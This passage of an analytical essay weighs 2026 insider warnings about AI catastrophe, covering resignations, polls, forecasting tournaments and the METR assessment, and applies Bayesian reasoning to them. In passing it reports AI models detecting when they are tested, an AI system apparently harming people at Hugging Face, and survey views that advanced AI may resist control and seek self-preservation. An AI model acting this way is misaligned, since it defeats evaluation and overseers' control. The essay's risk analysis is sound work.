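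Whether he meant the warning is a separate question from what he could have known. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. He also thought some colleagues were excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. He said that models now detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. So he had not uncovered a hidden danger and was mostly predicting how people would behave under pressure.

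### Earlier warnings from the same companies

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. The table compares the main cases with Coxon's.

| Warning | Given up | Gained | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | A job at Google, at the age of 75 | Freedom to speak about the risk | A change of mind about how soon general AI might arrive |
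| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Control over the fate of shares worth about $1.7–2 million | Freedom to criticise OpenAI, and later a public role | OpenAI's secret exit agreements |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint leadership of an OpenAI safety team | 6.1 million views, and soon a job at Anthropic | A charge that OpenAI put products before safety |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | A job on Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views in two days | A general warning that "the world is in peril" |
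| Open letter, July 2026 | Little | The prospect of a slower race for everyone | How many insiders wanted one, and how senior they were |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Shares due in two months | Over 115 million views | An account of what colleagues believed |

Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He does not seem to have been using this sacrifice to become famous. He did not mention it when he announced his resignation in April, and it only came out in May, in a comment on the website LessWrong, where he also wrote that he was a bit scared of media attention.

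After the news site Vox investigated, OpenAI said it had not cancelled any former employee's vested shares and would not. Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence of sincerity. He also supplied a fact that others could check. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, which forbade them even to mention that the agreements existed. This gave people a reason to be less reassured by how few former employees had complained. None of this is direct evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

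Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, took a smaller risk. Axios notes that people who had resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. But Hinton had changed his mind about general AI, which he once thought was decades away and came to think was closer, and he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He had spent his career developing the technology, so he had reasons not to reach that conclusion, as did the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria.

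Warning about AI has also not kept people from working in the industry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to speak about risks, six of them anonymously. Of those who gave their names, two now work at Anthropic and one leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Resigning in protest may therefore harm a researcher's career less than it seems to.

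The signers of the July 2026 letter risked even less, because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. Neither says how many employees could have signed, so readers cannot work out what share did, which would be more informative than the total. The signers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which someone worried about hacking or job losses might want without expecting anyone to die.

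### Are the warnings advertising?

Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real. But OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped for valuations above a trillion dollars, and he argues that investors will pay that only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. A warning that AI could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also handle everyday tasks such as office email, so the warning helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. Jones calls this "criti-hype" and suspects that the warnings are also meant to bring in regulations that would hold back rivals.

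The objection is harder to answer when the critic does not accuse anyone of lying. A company that promises to transform the world attracts employees who believe it can. Investors reward that belief, and people who doubt it work elsewhere. After a few years, everyone at the company might be sincerely alarmed, whether or not there was any danger.

If that is right, the warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a reader's estimate of how probable the hazard is. They would be a reason to lower that estimate only if companies talked more freely about dangers they knew to be imaginary than about real ones. This is possible, since admitting to a real danger could bring lawsuits.

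**Executives.** The simple version of the charge, that the warnings are advertising, fits the executives best, because they gain most directly if investors are impressed. Their calls for a slowdown don't show whether they are sincere, since slowing everyone would leave the leading companies in the lead. Their behaviour doesn't show it either. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A company might do that if it was only advertising, or if it truly feared AI but feared its rivals more.

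The warnings led a senator to propose banning the product, which would be a strange result if they were meant as advertising. Musk also compared AI with nuclear weapons long before he founded xAI. These are reasons to think that the executives believe at least part of what they say, but a listener who already knew their views learned very little from hearing them again.

Hubinger and Marks, who currently work at Anthropic, also have a financial interest if they own its shares. But Hubinger told the public that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build and was not clearly on track to find one. Someone trying to promote the company would rarely volunteer this a few weeks before a share sale. If both reassuring and damaging statements count as marketing, no statement could count against the theory that the warnings are marketing. This is a weakness in the argument that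 even Hubinger's admission suits Anthropic's brand because the company's reputation rests on being frank about danger.

The subtler version of the objection is a bigger problem for these employees. People choose to work on AI safety because they are worried, so their worry is unsurprising. Marks's remark about seniority fits two explanations equally well. Senior employees may have seen more of the evidence, or they may have joined early, when few people did so unless they already believed in the risk.

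**People who left.** Coxon and Kokotajlo put money at risk and criticised companies whose shares they held or had held, so it is hard to believe that they were promoting those companies. They gained attention, and Kokotajlo now runs a research organisation, but this is weak evidence of a "hoax", which implies that they do not believe their own warnings. However, people still hold the same beliefs when they resign, so if the culture of the AI companies produces groundless alarm, it will also produce resignations based on that alarm.

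Asking people outside these companies can partly avoid that problem. ABC News asked several, and they disagreed sharply. Peter Slattery, who studies the future of computing at MIT, gave the idea of runaway AI some credence but stressed how uncertain it was. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, had not yet seen a compelling argument for how it could happen, and worried more about people using AI to make biological weapons. As a group, insiders therefore seem more alarmed than outsiders. They may know more, or they may have been more alarmed to begin with, and listeners could not tell which from the September statements.

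### Why 115 million views prove nothing

Coxon's post got about 19 times as many views as Leike's 2024 post and over 100 times as many as Sharma's had in its first two days. Some news reports gave the number of views as the number of people who saw the post, although one person can view a post several times. Coxon was no more senior than Leike and had no better evidence.

Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed. By September, opposition to data centres, the huge buildings that house AI computers, had become a national issue in the United States. In two polls, at least 71% of people opposed having one nearby, and in a third, 77% worried about their electricity bills. Many people were already angry with AI companies when an employee said those companies might kill everyone, though electricity prices have nothing to do with whether he was right.

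Lichtenberg also describes the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge a claim more plausible if examples come to mind easily. When many people repeat the claim, it comes to mind more easily, so more people believe it and repeat it. This can happen with both true and false claims.

An information cascade is similar, except that everyone in it behaves sensibly. Suppose people judge a danger one after another. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and hears what the earlier people concluded. If the first two say "danger", the third should say it too, even if the third person's own evidence points to safety, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after the third person is in the same position.

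The crowd will end up alarmed about 69% of the time if there is a danger and about 31% of the time if there isn't. The agreement of a thousand people therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, exactly the same as the agreement of two people who judged for themselves.

The wide readership of Coxon's post is useful as evidence in one small way, because it gave anyone at Anthropic who thought he had misdescribed the mood there a strong reason to say so. Benton instead called the account "broadly accurate". His comment supports what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, but it isn't evidence that those beliefs are true.

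### What the polls measured

No major poll seems to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September, which would be needed to measure how far the warnings changed public opinion. The nearest earlier polls are Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* and a YouGov poll for Yahoo, which Android Central reported. YouGov had also asked about technology in general. The later polls are a Politico poll, which Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

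| Poll of Americans | What they were asked about | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Concern about "AI dominating humans" | 69% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity one day | More than half |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
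| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The 41% and the 73% are weak evidence that fear almost doubled in a few months, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will end". Verasight had also found nearly as much concern a year earlier by asking about domination. "Concern" is ambiguous too. A person can be very concerned about human extinction because it would be terrible, while thinking it very unlikely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which had arguably already happened at Hugging Face.

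Answers to the questions that pollsters did repeat suggest that opinion changed little. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents in August, and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, thought AI was having a negative effect on society. The margin of error is about three points for each figure and about four for the difference between them, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question was about extinction, so a larger change in that belief could have gone unnoticed.

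In YouGov polls, the share of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% that June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

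Who gives the warning may be part of the reason. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments that cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups had the same evidence about the hazard, so at least one of them was responding to something other than that evidence. The study also found that people supported its six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

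In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those same leaders. The two results are compatible, because someone can think the leaders are sincere and still not trust them to act well.

In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity. Nobody whose warning made news that September had said it was nearly that likely. The poll question set no time limit, so the answers are only loosely comparable with Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

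### What a careful listener should have learned

In this section, the hazard is that AI kills most or all people within ten years. How strongly September's events count as evidence for or against this hazard depends on what the listener already knew and believed.

The first case is a listener who had followed the earlier warnings and thought them sincere. Hinton, Kokotajlo, Leike and Sharma had all resigned within the previous 40 months, a rate of about 1.2 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such resignation in any given year is 70%. If a real hazard doubled the rate, the chance would be 91%, so another resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The ratio would be closer to 1 if one counted the other researchers who left over safety. Confirmation from Hubinger, Marks and Benton might raise it to 1.5. A second listener, who expected an insider to reveal a concealed danger and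 then heard that Coxon had seen no compromise on safety, could reasonably have learned nothing. For that listener the ratio is 1, which makes the range 1 to 1.5.

Someone who had suspected that the warnings were advertising should have changed their mind more. Suppose sincere researchers had an 80% chance of becoming this alarmed if the hazard is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Suppose also that the listener saw an even chance that the companies and their staff would issue such warnings regardless. The warnings before September were then 90% likely if the hazard is real and 60% likely if it is not, a ratio of 1.5. If the resignation and Hubinger's admission removed the suspicion completely, the ratio for all the warnings together would rise to 4, so the events of September would have multiplied this listener's odds that the hazard is real by about 2.7.

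People disagree mainly about the 20% figure. A sceptic who believes that AI companies produce sincere but groundless alarm might put it at 50%. The ratio for all the warnings would then be at most 1.6, and the September warnings would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

Someone who had never heard a warning about AI before September 2026 learned of the whole history of warnings at once. On the same assumptions, the ratio for that person is between 1.2 and 4. The lower figure applies to someone who remains suspicious and accepts the sceptic's figure.

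| Before September, the listener | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 1% becomes | A belief of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of earlier warnings and thought them sincere | 1 to 1.5 | 1% to 1.5% | 10% to 14% |
| Knew of them but suspected advertising | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.3% to 2.7% | 13% to 23% |
| Had never heard one | 1.2 to 4 | 1.2% to 3.9% | 12% to 31% |

These ranges are based on guesses, and they leave out the attack on Hugging Face. A listener who did not hear about the attack over the summer should count it as separate evidence. The ranges still give a rough limit on how much testimony of this kind can change a listener's estimate. To go from 10% to 95%, which is one way to read "almost certain", a listener would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171.

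## How warnings about AI can be checked before the hazard occurs

The resignations and posts of September 2026 could multiply a listener's odds of an AI catastrophe by at most 4. Anyone who wants to know more has to look beyond testimony, and many people look to experts' published probabilities. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on those probabilities at all.

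### The case against the numbers

A forecaster can usually defend a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. We learn nothing from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species about whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. No such theory exists for technological progress and government policy, so estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

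They also argue that a track record cannot show who exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

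Those numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred is about a rare event, and luck on the rest hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, the better one would gain 0.0025 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting that difference would take (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)², or about 1,100 questions. Detecting a habit of exaggerating rare dangers therefore requires a forecaster's record on many unrelated dangers, and nobody who forecasts AI extinction has such a record. Even if someone did, a critic could doubt that the skill carried over to AI, as with the seed questions on Montserrat.

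Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Their claim also has no reference class, theory or record behind it. But they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, whereas Price placed it on whoever wants to dismiss a catastrophe.

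Listeners may not need to settle how likely a hazard is before taking a precaution that requires little money or effort. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. All of those estimates would justify a precaution worth taking at a 0.1% chance. The disagreement matters for a precaution worth taking only at 5% or more, because some of the estimates would justify it and others would not.

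Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event, but they want the reasons published with the number. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because people can check them.

### Did the accurate forecasters worry more?

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. They argued in teams, and the organisers paid for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. The overall estimates below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

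| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Hardly any of the experts or superforecasters changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would prove them wrong any time soon. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried than their fields as a whole.

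By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its summary of the results, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
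| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, were further off. One general advance in AI lay behind all four results, so the ratio for a single question, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, is a fairer measure of how strongly they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the results had been unrelated, the combined ratio would have been about 65 to 1.

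Experts may also expect too much of the technology they know. They were further off than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts don't always beat other forecasters on AI either. In contests that began in 2021, forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

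The correlations between individuals' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The institute did not report this comparison for the AI questions alone. It would probably reveal little about whose long-term estimates are right, because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to most of the short-term questions and so would have similar scores.

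Participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Their skill shows that they understood their colleagues, which may or may not help in understanding AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which two of the tournament's organisers helped to write before it began, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is so slow.

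### From faster progress to greater risk

In 2025 the institute started a panel that answers new questions every month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI agents. The panel's members underestimated much else too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several sets of forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. So the people with the most to gain from hype have a better recent record on the speed of progress than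 those who discounted it.

A record of predicting the speed of AI progress is relevant to the hazard only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The panel estimated the size of this effect in May and June 2026, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

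| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a listener accepts these figures, ignores anything between the two scenarios and at first gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance. The risk by 2100 is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If forecasts underestimate progress for several years and the listener raises the 20% to 60% in response, the risk rises to 6.8%. The scored forecasts are therefore a reason to worry more, but they do not test the 10% and the 2%, which remain judgements.

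The panel also forecasts smaller disasters, and those forecasts may be scored much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters doubt that the harm would reach the scale of a global catastrophe, but they gave this smaller disaster a 70% chance, so they are not generally less worried about AI than experts are.

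AI models now also make such forecasts. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute reports that four leading models gave a median estimate of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with the human experts' 2%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test that July. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers don't yet know how much this skill declines on more unusual questions. The models were also trained on much of what people worried about AI have written, so their 6% estimate doesn't independently confirm those people's warnings.

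A more direct approach is to look for events on which the two sides disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried this. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was therefore about things that neither side expected to learn by 2030.

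### Alarms about what a model can do

A claim that an AI system has a dangerous ability can be tested as soon as the system exists. Two such warnings, made seven years apart, turned out differently.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released only a small version, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. Larger versions followed in May and August. By then two researchers had published a copy of the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

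OpenAI was right that GPT-2's text could fool people. Readers in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The forecast of harm looked much weaker after nine months with little sign of misuse, although spam written with the model could have gone unrecognized. OpenAI had given no probability of misuse, so nobody can say how much those nine months should count against its forecast.

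The second alarm came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The same month, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

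People outside Anthropic thus partly confirmed the alarm about Mythos within two months. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so other developers might have reached the same level by about November. The restriction could therefore give defenders some time but not lasting protection. However, Epoch AI used public evidence and could not check what Anthropic had not made public.

Neither case tested a warning of extinction, but an AI ability can be one step towards it. Suppose a listener thinks a catastrophe requires AI that can break into well-defended systems unaided, gives that ability a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% if it does. The listener's overall estimate of catastrophe is then 2%. A test that confirms the ability raises the estimate to 4%, and repeating the demonstration can't raise it further. If the listener had already been 90% sure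 that the ability was coming, the estimate would rise only from 3.6% to 4%. People who expect an ability should therefore change their estimates very little when it is demonstrated. They should change them much more if it fails to arrive by 2030.

### When only an outsider can see the evidence

AI companies hold some of the most useful evidence. Anthropic allowed METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This bears on the hazard because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, as both optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel agreed.

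Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it either.

How much the redaction matters depends on how much a reader trusts METR. Suppose a careful assessor would report a doubling 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. A reader who trusts METR and initially thought a doubling was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 89% after the report. If the evidence were public, other researchers might catch half of the mistaken reports. The likelihood ratio would then rise from 8 to 16 and the reader's estimate to 94%, which is only slightly higher.

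For a reader who sees an even chance that METR would report a doubling whatever it found, the likelihood ratio is only 90/55, or 1.6, and the estimate rises to 62%. Open evidence could have taken this reader most of the way to 94%. Redaction makes a report much less convincing to people who don't already trust the assessor, but has little effect on those who do.

METR also said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. This should reassure readers who feared that METR would repeat Anthropic's claims, but not those who suspect METR of being too ready to see danger. Anthropic's own statement five days later is more useful to those skeptics. In a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties, the company said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It added that it was relying on its expectations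 of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

A second assessor with the same access, chosen by people who doubt the first, would help the most sceptical readers. Publishing the redacted evidence a year or two later, when it would be of little use to competitors, would also help them and would give METR a track record on this kind of judgement.

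### What surveys of researchers add

The September warnings came from people who had chosen to work at a few companies, or had recently left them. Surveys cover a wider group of researchers. The largest series, by the research group AI Impacts, had rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a round in which 2,778 researchers took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe).

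Narayanan and Kapoor object that worried researchers may be more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. In *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey. Even a better-conducted survey would be a poor guide if researchers shared the same mistakes, as they did about the pace of AI. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Experts who misjudged AI's abilities by so much may also overestimate or underestimate the harm it will do.

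Field surveyed researchers to find out why they disagree. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (only about ten people) worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so some must have held both views.

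The least worried respondents knew least about the ideas behind the warnings. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as power and self-preservation. According to the paper's summary, only 21% of all respondents had heard of it, although the detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. Field concludes that the discipline needs to explain its basic concepts better. But worried people have more reason to read about AI risk, so concern may have led to familiarity rather than the reverse. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

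With a 10% response rate, the 77% could be far from the true figure. If half of the 979 people who did not answer would have agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 53%.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. Experts with settled views are probably less swayed by wording, as one of the institute's staff suggested, but nobody had tested this.

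Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. We cannot infer a probability from such an answer, or from a signature on the open letter of July 2026. Surveys do show that concern extends well beyond the people who make headlines, but they are much weaker evidence that the concern is justified, because researchers who read the same papers do not judge independently.

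### What a person giving a warning can do

People who warn about AI can make their warnings easier to check. Experiments support only some of the usual advice on how to do this, and the rest relies on argument.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| State a probability | Experiments: it improved decisions about frost and partly protected warners from blame, though small probabilities also seemed less credible |
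| Give a date and define the outcome | Argument: without them nobody can score the forecast |
| State the conditions | Argument, and cases such as the 2014 Ebola forecast |
| Name observations that would lower the concern | Argument: the collaboration between worried people and sceptics found few strong ones |
| Separate evidence from judgement | Argument, from economic models of advice |
| Disclose interests | Argument, from the same models |
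| Publish misses | Argument, plus a hint from the COVID-19 modellers, whose forecasts improved after they began to see their results |

Because the format affects people so strongly, it seems sensible to give a small probability in both formats, as in "1%, or 1 in 100". No experiment described here has tested that combination.

A probability is of little use if the outcome is vague. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction, a much more alarming claim. Careful definitions can produce odd results too, but they make it clear why an event does or does not count. The institute's panel had forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an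 AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because both models were already on sale, so nobody could claim it afterwards as a success.

A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another reason to attach conditions to a forecast. AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. A single figure for the risk therefore mixes the danger with guesses about what everyone will do to reduce it. Unlike a bare "5%", a forecast of "6% if nobody outside the companies tests new models, 3% if governments require it" shows a legislator what the speaker thinks a law would achieve.

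An expert who warns about a hazard can say beforehand which test results would lower their concern, and by how much. Suppose the expert gives the hazard a 10% chance and proposes a test that a new model should pass 80% of the time if there is no hazard and 40% of the time if there is. A pass should lower the estimate to about 5%, and a failure should raise it to 25%. Raising the estimate after a failure but leaving it at 10% after a pass would be inconsistent, because if a failure is evidence for the hazard, a pass must be evidence against it. If the expert publishes both estimates before the test, readers can hold the expert to them. A pass should lower the estimate by less if the model can detect that it is being tested.

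Evan Hubinger's statement in September met part of this standard. He gave a probability (more than 10%), a period and a definite outcome. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, which is closer to a factual claim that colleagues could dispute. In the versions the press reported, he did not name a condition or result that would lower his estimate.

Todd has published some of his forecasts that turned out wrong. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, a figure he later called "woefully off". He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Admitting these errors hurt him less than it might have, because AI that advances faster than expected supports what he has argued for years. Readers learn more when someone admits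 an error that weakens their own warning. Todd's closest example is his forecast that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.
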